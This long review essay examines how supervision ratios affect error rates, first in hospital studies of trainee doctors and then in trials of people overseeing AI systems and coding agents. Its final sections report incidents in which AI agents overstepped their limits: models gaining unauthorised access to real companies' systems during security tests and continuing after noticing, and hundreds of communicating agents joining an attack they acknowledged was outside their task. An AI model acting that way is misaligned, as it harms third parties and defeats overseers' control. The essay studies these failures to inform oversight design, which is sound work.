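Senior doctors attend the cases where they expect trouble and leave trainees the easier ones. This makes thin supervision look safer than it is, and sometimes safer than close supervision. Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 easy operations and 1,000 hard ones. Without a senior surgeon, the complication rate rises from 2% to 3% in the easy operations and from 10% to 15% in the hard ones. Seniors leave trainees alone for 500 easy operations and 100 hard ones. The unsupervised operations then have 30 complications in 600 (5%), while the other 1,400 operations have 100 (7.1%). The unsupervised operations have the lower complication rate, even though the senior's absence raised the rate for both easy and hard operations.

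Researchers could reveal the harm by comparing cases of similar difficulty, but only if the records show how difficult each case was. In the British hip fracture study, for example, the unsupervised trainees still appeared to do better after adjustment. Before surgery, 9.3% of the supervised trainees' patients had kidney failure, compared with 6.1% of the unsupervised trainees'. Goh and colleagues think careful choice of patients is the likely reason for the apparent advantage. Hospitals had also chosen the trainees, since those working alone should already have shown they could do the operation.

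The same bias can affect ratios. Plastic Surgery Practice reports that the University of Michigan's own hospitals let one anaesthesiologist cover four theatres only in rare situations.

Other staff can also make thin supervision look safer by compensating when a supervisor is stretched. In the 2017 UK study of intensive care, deaths rose little further once an intensivist had more than 12 patients. *What is the optimal patient intensivist ratio* quotes a commentary by Viglianti and Iwashyna, who suspect that other staff were taking on some of the work. If so, the patients really were about as safe and the study measured their risk correctly, but it doesn't show that a hospital without those colleagues could run the same ratio. Compensation may also move the harm to patients outside the study, for example if a doctor leaves another ward to help.

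### What researchers count

Closer supervision can make care look worse, because people who watch more closely find more errors. A ward might have 100 errors a month, of which staff record 40. If a senior doctor joins the team and prevents 25 of those errors, but staff now record 60% of the remaining 75, the recorded total rises from 40 to 45 although the true number has fallen by a quarter.

This may have happened in the Boston ward trial. A senior doctor on morning rounds might notice and record a forgotten test that nobody would have recorded otherwise. Reviewers who did not know which arm a patient was in could not correct for this, so the true benefit of the senior's presence may have been larger than the published 15%.

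The effect is well documented for blood clots. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (*Evaluation of surveillance bias*, 2013) found that hospitals with higher quality scores gave preventive treatment to more of their patients but had higher risk-adjusted clot rates. Hospitals that did more scans found more clots.

Error rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Ikeda and colleagues found drug errors in 0.10% of operations, compared with 0.37% to 0.75% in earlier studies from other countries. They note that studies in which someone watches the work tend to find more errors than studies of past records. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* reviews studies that searched hospital records for clues to harm. Studies found 38.7 harmful events per 100 admissions where the reviewers had little concern about whether the search method suited the review's question,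 and 10.7 where this was unclear.

*Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* says that closer watching can affect, to some degree, how often every outcome is detected except deaths from all causes. But most errors don't kill anyone, so deaths can stay flat while errors rise.

A large rise in harm may change the death rate very little. In the iCOMPARE trial of interns' hours, about 12.5% of patients died within 30 days. The review of record searches estimates about 30 harmful events per 100 admissions. If one in 100 of those events were fatal, they would kill 0.3% of patients. A 50% rise in harmful events would then raise the death rate from 12.5% to 12.65%. Under the trial's rules, flexible hours would count as worse only if the difference were more than six times as large.

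Researchers can use a measure that closer watching may distort or one that misses most harm. The best studies use both, and have observers check every group equally closely.

### Short peaks and busy hospitals

An average ratio can hide harm on the busiest days, as Kahn and colleagues suspected. Suppose a patient's daily risk of death is 1% when the intensivist has up to 12 patients and 2% when there are more. If the intensivist has nine patients every day, a patient's risk over four days is about 4%. If the intensivist has six patients for three days and 18 on the fourth, the average is still nine, but the risk is about 5%.

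The 2025 study of two US health systems by Gershengorn and colleagues has this weakness. Kahn and colleagues avoided it and still found no harm, but even a day may be too long a period to measure over. In the Philadelphia theatres, Epstein and Dexter counted supervision lapses as short as five minutes. *Patient Mortality Is Associated With Staff Resources and Workload in the ICU* (Neuraz, Guérin and colleagues, 2015) measured staffing shift by shift in France and found twice the odds of death above 14 patients per doctor, but it was small, covering 5,718 stays in eight units.

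Differences between hospitals can make thin supervision look more or less harmful than it is. A hospital with few supervisors may also be short of nurses, which would exaggerate the harm. A busy hospital may be a large centre with very experienced staff, which would hide it. These differences can be large even within one health system. Among the 29 units that Kahn and colleagues studied, the share of patients who died in intensive care within 28 days ranged from 3.8% to 17%. The share of patients' shifts in which a nurse had three or more patients ranged from 1.8% to 19.1%.

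The 14% increase in deaths and complications that Burns and colleagues found is small next to such differences. Comparing a unit with itself removes lasting differences between units, but not differences between its busy and quiet days. A flu outbreak, for example, brings in more patients and may also bring in sicker ones.

### How many patients a study needs

Randomisation deals with the choice of easy cases and with differences between hospitals, but a randomised trial can still be too small. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

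n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of bad outcomes in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the usual standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of meeting it if the difference is real. For the increase from 5.06% to 5.75% in the anaesthesia study, this gives

n = 7.84 × 0.1022 ÷ 0.0000476 ≈ 17,000.

A trial would therefore need about 34,000 patients in total. The table shows the chance that trials as large as those already run would detect the same increase, if each had two equal groups and measured the same outcome.

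| Trial | Patients | Chance of detecting a rise from 5.06% to 5.75% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior doctor on morning rounds, Boston | 1,259 | 8% |
| Intensivist in the unit overnight, Philadelphia | 1,598 | 9% |
| Remote intensive care rounds, Brazil | 17,024 | 51% |
| Trial of adequate size | About 34,000 | 80% |

A trial has a 5% chance of a significant result even when there is no difference, so 8% and 9% are only slightly better than having no ability to detect one. With 800 patients in each group, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the rate rose from 5.06% to about 8.6%. The Boston trial had a better chance of detecting a difference than these figures suggest because it counted errors, which are much more common than deaths or major complications.

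Even 34,000 patients is a low estimate, because the calculation treats their outcomes as independent. A trial of ratios would probably have to assign whole hospitals to one ratio or another, and patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. If each hospital supplied 500 patients and just 1% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between hospitals, the trial would need six times as many patients, or about 100,000 per group. Letting each hospital try both ratios in turn would reduce that number.

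Halving the difference a study has to detect roughly quadruples the number of patients it needs. Detecting the smaller increase in the anaesthesia study, from 5.06% to 5.25%, takes about 213,000 patients per group, and Burns and colleagues had only slightly more than that. Detecting a rise in deaths from 12.5% to 12.65%, as in the iCOMPARE example, would take more than 750,000 per group. Dexter, Hindman and colleagues (2024) write in *Patient and Operational Factors Do Not Substantively Affect the Annual Departmental Quality* that teamwork in operating theatres probably affects patients' outcomes, but that nobody has shown a direct link, partly because the studies would have to be so large.

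### The ratios that nobody has tested

Almost no study removes supervision completely. An anaesthesiologist directed every operation that Burns and colleagues analysed. In the US veterans' hospitals, the senior surgeon was usually in the room even when not taking part. The Philadelphia trainees had to phone someone senior about serious events. When such studies find "no difference", they have compared two kinds of supervision, so they provide little evidence about the effect of having none.

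The number of workers per supervisor varies even less, mainly because of rules. Medicare's payment rules stop at four operations per anaesthesiologist. Epstein and Dexter point out that accreditation rules at the time did not let an anaesthesiologist supervise more than two trainees, so evidence about supervising three or four people came from work with nurse anaesthetists. Researchers can study only the ratios hospitals use, and hospitals mostly use ratios somebody has already judged safe. If harm rises steeply at six or eight workers, these studies would not show it.

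*A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure* is a rare exception. Ward teams at Harbor-UCLA Medical Center in Los Angeles normally had five trainees for each senior doctor. The hospital added a senior doctor and split some of these teams in two, with three trainees in one half and two in the other. Trainees and seniors thought the smaller teams had more time for patients and better teaching. Deaths, readmissions and length of stay did not differ.

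That result is weak evidence that five trainees per senior are safe. The smaller teams had only 184 patients, compared with 990 in the normal ones, so the study had about a 7% chance of detecting an increase like the one in anaesthesia. Splitting a team presumably also splits its patients, so the study changed the number of cases per supervisor as well as the number of workers.

Simulation could test a wider range of supervision ratios without endangering anyone. *Effects of levels of clinical supervision during simulated ICU scenarios* (Piquette, Mylopoulos and LeBlanc, 2012) randomly assigned 54 trainees to treat a simulated emergency with a supervisor in the room, immediately available or at a distance. It analysed what people said to each other and did not vary the ratio. A similar study could give one supervisor four, eight or 16 simulated patients at once and count the errors the supervisor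 missed, although people may behave differently when no real patient is at risk.

### Which designs show most about ratios

The Boston and Philadelphia trials are among the best studies of supervision, but they are poor evidence about ratios because they changed where the senior doctor was, not how many trainees or patients the doctor had. The table leaves them out and ranks the other designs from most to least informative about ratios.

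| Design | Main weakness | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised trial of the ratio itself | Needs tens of thousands of patients to detect modest harm | None of adequate size |
| Ratio changes for a reason unrelated to the patients | Other things may change at the same time | One US unit with 7.5 to 15 beds per intensivist in different periods |
| Same unit compared on busy and quiet days | Patients may be sicker on busy days | Kahn and colleagues |
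| Similar patients matched across different ratios | Unrecorded differences between patients and hospitals | Burns and colleagues |
| Ratio averaged over a stay and compared across units | Hides peaks, and units differ | Gershengorn and colleagues |
| Malpractice claims | Leave out patients who came to no harm | Claims from five US insurers |

The order is not strict, since a very large matched study can be more useful than a small study of a staffing change. The anaesthesia study is the only large one that measured an oversight ratio during each operation. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel* notes that the studies of patients per intensive care doctor are all observational and calculate the ratio in different ways.

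### Whether the conflicting results fit together

Thin supervision may cause little harm on average, because colleagues usually cope and most patients never need the supervisor urgently. The harm would then fall mainly on fragile patients who need the supervisor at the same time as someone else. If so, small trials would find no increase in harm, very large studies would find a small one, and studies of high-risk patients would sometimes find a larger one. Studies have found roughly this pattern, for example in overlapping surgery.

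This explanation is also a little too convenient, because most of the biases hide harm and a critic could use them to dismiss every study that finds none. But some of those studies limit how large the harm could be. If the upper end of the interval in the study by Kahn and colleagues applied to each additional patient, doubling an intensivist's list from 12 to 24 would raise the daily risk of death by about 9%. In anaesthesia, going from supervising no more than two operations to supervising more than three raised the odds of death or a major complication by 9% to 21%. The two results are only just compatible if supervision matters equally in both settings. It probably matters more in an operating theatre, where more of the supervisor's decisions are urgent.

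The biases do not explain why the UK study of intensive care found a U-shaped curve between the ratio and deaths while the 2025 US study found no link, because both studies counted deaths and averaged the ratio over each patient's stay. Two other large studies also found no link, so the UK result is more likely the misleading one.

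## What trials show when people supervise AI systems

The hospital studies varied how much supervision human workers had. In some recent trials, a doctor still supervises, but an AI system does part of the work. Others test how well people check the work of software agents. These trials measure how many mistakes a supervisor catches and how long checking takes, which together limit how many agents one person can oversee.

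### An AI system that takes patients' histories

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that questions patients by text chat. During the chat, g-AMIE must not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment, and a separate AI agent screens each reply for such advice. Afterwards, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later reads all this, edits it, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up. This supervision is indirect but strict, because the patient gets no advice until the doctor has approved it.

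Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, and the same actor repeated each scenario three times: with g-AMIE, with an early-career doctor, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians, like g-AMIE, were not allowed to give advice. More experienced doctors then supervised every case without knowing who had taken the history, and a third set of doctors rated the results.

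| Who took the history | Gave no individual advice | Top diagnosis correct | Rate of invented or misremembered details | Cases where the supervisor's edits improved the diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g-AMIE | 90.0% | 81.7% | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| Early-career doctors | 71.7% | 53.3% | 21% | 20.0% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 91.7% | 63.3% | 14.3% | 16.7% |

g-AMIE did better than both human groups on most measures, but the comparison is unfair to the humans. Doctors normally discuss a diagnosis with the patient as they go, and none of the clinicians had trained for text consultations in which they could not. Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

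g-AMIE's mistakes could matter. In one case it missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The supervising doctors were generally good at correcting invented details, yet their edits as a whole did not clearly help. With g-AMIE, the edits improved the diagnosis in four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split that uneven would arise by chance about one time in 20.

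Perhaps a supervisor can add little when the worker is more accurate than the supervisor, and sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. But many edits only shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by cutting the reasons for a diagnosis, and the raters may have marked the notes down for that. The patients were actors, so nobody could check whether the edits would have improved anyone's health.

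Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation. At that rate, a doctor could handle about 1.7 times as many patients in the same hours (1 ÷ 0.6). This estimate is rough because the consultation times came from an earlier study, but it shows why a doctor who reads every case cannot oversee ten times as many, however good the AI system is. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

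### Mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two

The best evidence from real patients comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. According to *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* in The ASCO Post, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or to a group in which AI decided whether one radiologist or two should read each mammogram. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

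About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group were each read by only one radiologist, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If two radiologists read each of the others, 100 mammograms take about 110 readings instead of 200. That is a 45% reduction, close to the 44% measured in the trial.

The researchers counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next, to learn whether radiologists missed more cancers with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results.

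| Per 1,000 women screened | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports interval cancer rates that correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group. The AI group passed the trial's noninferiority test. A rough calculation from those counts gives a range from about 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to about 18% more, so the trial does not prove that AI reduces them.

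Other results favour the AI group more clearly. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the ratio of cancers found as 1.29, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.51. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with two radiologists. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

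Still, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some may never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, takes the more hopeful view because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

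A radiologist still looked at every mammogram in MASAI. The trial shows that a second human check adds little for most mammograms if AI can pick out the cases that need one. Senior surgeons make a similar choice when they decide which operations to join, but the studies of surgeons, unlike MASAI, did not test that choice by randomisation.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests how much the remaining radiologist contributes. An AI system and two radiologists assessed the same mammograms. Compared with the two radiologists, the AI system and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers, and the AI system alone found 2% fewer (interval from 7% fewer to 4% more). The human reader therefore seems to add a little. This finding applies to a narrow task that uses one kind of image and on which researchers have tested AI for years.

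### Checking fewer decisions as trust grows

Some medical AI services have a person check every reply. Vedadi and colleagues describe one called Mo, a chat agent from the French health company Alan, whose replies a general practitioner must rate within 15 minutes. ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India, refers only the questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. One group of nurse-midwives can support many more conversations this way, but only if the system correctly identifies the questions it cannot answer. The Harvard surgical trainees often failed to call about important events, and an AI system could fail in the same way.

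Utah's prescription pilot reduces doctors' checks in steps. In January 2026 the state began letting software from Doctronic renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Under the plan first announced, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before they go to a pharmacy. After that, the software can issue renewals in that class without a doctor approving each one first. ACGME's draft rules for trainees suggest a similar kind of threshold.

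If doctors check 250 renewals and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (3 ÷ 250, a standard approximation for the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, 10,000 later renewals would include about 120 errors. To rule out an error rate above one in 1,000, doctors would have to check about 3,000 renewals without finding an error. These calculations apply to later renewals only if the cases resemble the early ones and the software hasn't changed.

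Checking a random sample after the first stage would help, but small samples reliably detect only frequent problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates how many audits are needed under a proposed system in which AI developers would have to explain their agents' work to outsiders. If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. By the same formula, it takes about 460 if the failure rate is 1%.

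### Defects that pass the tests

Developers who oversee coding agents often rely on automated tests to show whether the code works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Because agents' code is hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

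An experiment published in October 2026 shows how risky that is. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and make changes. Before handing in their work, they had to pass a set of automatic checks, which the researchers warned them covered only basic functions.

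Each participant received two correct programs, two with a fault that made the checks fail, and two with a silent defect, meaning the program was wrong but still passed the checks. In one task with a silent defect, the program had to add up a customer's bill, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

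Participants readily noticed the faults that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one (79%), they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the experiment, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. After seeing their results, they fixed 51% of the defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first, but their confidence hardly changed. In this experiment, confidence was therefore almost useless as a sign that the work was sound.

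Few of these people were careless in the ordinary sense. The table follows the 71 tasks from the first check to the repair.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant never checked a risk specific to the task. Many of these participants asked the agent to "check" its own code or reran an old example. In five other misses, the participant had evidence of the defect on the screen but did not recognise it.

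Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This lends some support to the hospital practice of having fully trained doctors supervise, since a person who has only learned to manage agents may not know what to look for.

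A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a program that failed its checks. When one correct program came between the failure and the defect, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, an agent that is nearly always correct may be harder to supervise than one that fails often, because its supervisor has fewer reminders to check.

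Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. But if careful checking takes close to twice as long, a person who checks carefully can oversee only about half as many agents as one who does not.

These were short exercises with planted defects, and one participant said the low stakes were a reason to check less. Detection varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so 39% is not a general rate for software. The gap between confidence and accuracy is probably more general, because it appears in other studies too.

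### A clearer display that did not make people more accurate

One possible remedy is to show supervisors more clearly what an agent has done. That information is often already recorded. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed. But the records are long, and few people read them closely.

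In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (February 2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested several ways to display the work of a web-browsing agent. Their final design listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Twelve people used it to judge whether the agent's answers were right.

The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations. A value around 0.2 is usually considered small and one around 0.8 large. People found errors faster with the new design (g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy hardly improved (g = 0.18). People who missed an error with the new design were considerably more confident that the agent was correct than people who missed one with the old display (g = 0.85).

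With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is still a concern. The researchers' earlier tests may explain it, because people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Displays that emphasised the overall process made this worse, since a sensible plan can hide a mistake in one of its steps. A senior doctor who hears a trainee's tidy summary without seeing the patient has much the same problem.

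Faster review would let one person oversee more agents, but on this evidence that person would miss about as many errors per agent as before and would be less likely to suspect they had missed any.

### When output grows faster than review

Experiments last an hour or two, but companies have to review agents' work every day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews.

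The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI, but cannot tell how much of the rest it caused. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
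| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The first three rows are relative to early 2025. The total number of changes tripled and the unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32%, so about nine times as many changes went through without human review.

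The steady rate of reversals is the study's most encouraging result. It could mean that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, or that AI reviewers caught what people used to catch. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and people may notice fewer problems when fewer of them read the code, just as hospitals that scanned fewer patients found fewer blood clots. He and colleagues accept that reversals miss many defects, and conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

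The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if people have a fairly fixed amount of careful attention and handle extra work by approving it.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in open-source software, the share of agents' pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human work. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes, so people may be saving their attention for riskier changes.

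Bodkin and colleagues found that people reviewed a much smaller share of changes from high-volume accounts. Across projects from 224 organisations, they identified 42 accounts that had at least 300 pull requests accepted in a single quarter, or about five per working day. People reviewed roughly half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but less than 30% by 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the share fell less, to about 40%. Among other accounts' changes that showed no sign of AI use, it stayed at about 80%.

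Both findings can be true, because *3100 Opinions* averages across projects, which gives little weight to a few very busy accounts. Bodkin and colleagues chose the busy accounts by volume, whether or not they used AI. Among ordinary accounts, the gap between changes with and without signs of AI use disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Review seems to lapse mainly because one account produces a lot of code, and less because an AI system wrote it.

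### Several agents at once

In most of these experiments, each person checked one piece of work at a time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, however, began with a study in which 12 people ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out the cost of aquarium passes. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 produced a wrong result. In one, the participant believed an agent's log that listed three items as added to the shopping cart, when the cart held only two. Another participant said it was hard to go back to a task after missing the moment to check it. But nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so the errors may have had nothing to do with multitasking.

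In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, November 2026), one scientist directed five AI agents in three experiments at a US national laboratory. A lead agent took instructions from the scientist and passed work to four specialists, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and reported the results. The arrangement resembles a ward team, with the lead agent in the role of the experienced trainee.

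An AI system then searched the complete record of messages for errors that someone had corrected. Of the specialists' errors that the scientist or an agent caught, the scientist caught 12% in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Nobody knows how many errors went uncaught, so the scientist's share of all errors was probably lower.

The agents caught most of the rest, including many of their own errors. The lead agent made 45% to 61% of all the errors in the record and caught 41% to 48% of them. The scientist has therefore not necessarily failed by catching a low share of the errors, just as a senior doctor has not failed when a nurse or pharmacist corrects an intern's order before the doctor sees it.

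It matters more which errors only the scientist would have noticed. In one case, the lead agent had confirmed that the smallest step between measurements was set to 0.01 mm. The setting had not taken effect, and the scientist saw from a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 mm apart. In another, the measurements had drifted towards the wrong kind of structure in the sample. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the scientist noticed results that made no physical sense. The scientist also made mistakes, such as giving the wrong data folder, and the agents caught some of them.

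The figures come from one scientist, one laboratory and three experiments, so they may not apply elsewhere. The rise to 26% could reflect practice, a different kind of experiment or chance. Human annotators who checked samples of the AI system's classifications also disagreed with some of them.

None of these studies varied the number of agents per person, so they cannot show how quickly oversight gets worse as the number grows. An experiment that did so would be far easier to run than a hospital trial of ratios. Researchers could randomly assign people one, two, four or eight coding agents, plant the same silent defects in the agents' work, and count how many people missed. Because people miss these defects so often, about 350 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 61% to 71%, before allowing for differences between people. Fixing the time available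 in some groups and letting others take as long as they like would show whether people with more agents slow down or check less.

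## How AI agents differ from trainee doctors as workers to be supervised

Until someone runs that experiment, hospital studies remain the main evidence on ratios, and they apply only as far as an agent behaves like a trainee. Some doctors and policy researchers think the two are similar enough for an AI system to earn autonomy in stages, as trainees do. Others think the comparison leads people to build the wrong kind of oversight. Much of the dispute is about specific differences between agents and trainees. Some of these differences call for more oversight, meaning fewer agents per person or more checks on each piece of work, and others allow less.

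### Proposals to license AI as a clinician

In 2025, US rules for medical software suited narrow tools, such as one that classifies lung lesions, better than a general model that can interpret blood tests, suggest doses and answer patients. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) therefore proposed licensing such models much as states license doctors and nurse practitioners. In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed the idea in JAMA, especially for systems that work without human supervision. The table compares the two schemes as described by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

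| Stage | Doctors | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | Degree and national exams | Technical tests of set competencies | At least the median recent human score on all three national licensing exams |
| Supervised practice | Specialist training | Pilot at accredited centres | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases |
| Permitted work | Approved services, patients and autonomy | Approved functions, patients and autonomy | A defined scope in one setting, such as taking histories but not prescribing |
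| Renewal | Continuing education and periodic tests | Updated tests every year | New licence every one or two years |

The case for licensing AI is partly about supervision ratios. Bergman told Penn LDI that using AI to help existing clinicians do more cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, and that only systems that handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision could.

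The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, is considering something similar. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on assessing generative AI's competence in a way inspired by how doctors are trained. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes an approach with two parts, one like board exams and one like supervised practice. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model state law from the think tank Cicero Institute, has three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy. It would also require a two-thirds vote of the governing board for any rule that restricts what AI may do, which could make it hard to tighten the rules after a problem.

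*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three stages for an AI system within a single clinic. At first the system would only flag problems. It would then make recommendations for a person to review, and finally act by itself in a few defined tasks under continued supervision. It would move up a stage only after building a record of reliable work.

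A key question is whether AI systems fail in the ways people do. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, think many AI errors, such as lapses in judgement, are analogous to human ones, although they say it is unresolved who would be responsible for them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, emphasises errors that are less typical of people, such as language models inventing answers, losing track of long tasks, and responding differently to small changes in wording.

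If AI agents make different errors from trainee doctors, exams designed for people will test for the wrong ones. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) argues that passing a board-style exam no longer shows readiness, because a model can pass and still be unreliable with patients. Bressman criticises Utah's prescription pilot for letting software prescribe before anyone has agreed what training and testing it needs. Bressman still favours licensing, so the objection is to Utah's way of granting autonomy. Bressman's argument suggests that the supervised period should count for more than the exam.

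Other critics reject the comparison itself. Zivian Health, a company that sells services in this area, says that AI "is not a resident" and that the wrong mental model may lead to the wrong oversight. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that making doctors the final check shifts responsibility from developers to busy doctors, who cannot reliably catch the errors of complex systems.

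There is also little experience with autonomous medical AI to learn from. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build, study or use medical AI in the US. They found that systems sold as autonomous work under almost total human oversight in practice.

### Asking for help

Trainee doctors who can get help do about as well without a senior doctor watching as with one, but only if they ask for that help. AI systems often don't ask. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a study by Arora and colleagues in which high-performing medical models frequently overstated their confidence or failed to refer uncertain cases to a clinician.

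Agents may also continue when they should stop. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model stopped after concluding that the systems were real, but it usually continued when researchers re-ran it from earlier points in the run. Another continued after it was unable to abort its task.

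Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the models to attack anything. But the incidents show that a supervisor cannot rely on an agent to notice when it goes beyond its task. Clearer limits may help, since one of the models became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

This difference is a reason for closer supervision. Trainees in the Philadelphia night trial had to phone a supervisor, so its reassuring result does not apply to agents that decide for themselves when to ask. The Harvard rules on when to call are a better guide, and developers can go further by making the software halt an agent before certain actions, regardless of the model's output. The agent also needs a way to stop itself, and someone has to respond when it does.

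### The same mistake in many copies

Ten trainees have different teachers, habits and blind spots, but ten agents may be copies of one model, which can make the same mistake without communicating. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four separate runs of the same model attacked the same real company.

Agents that communicate can spread a failure further. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents were in contact, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents already in contact when it began, more than 90% soon took part, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

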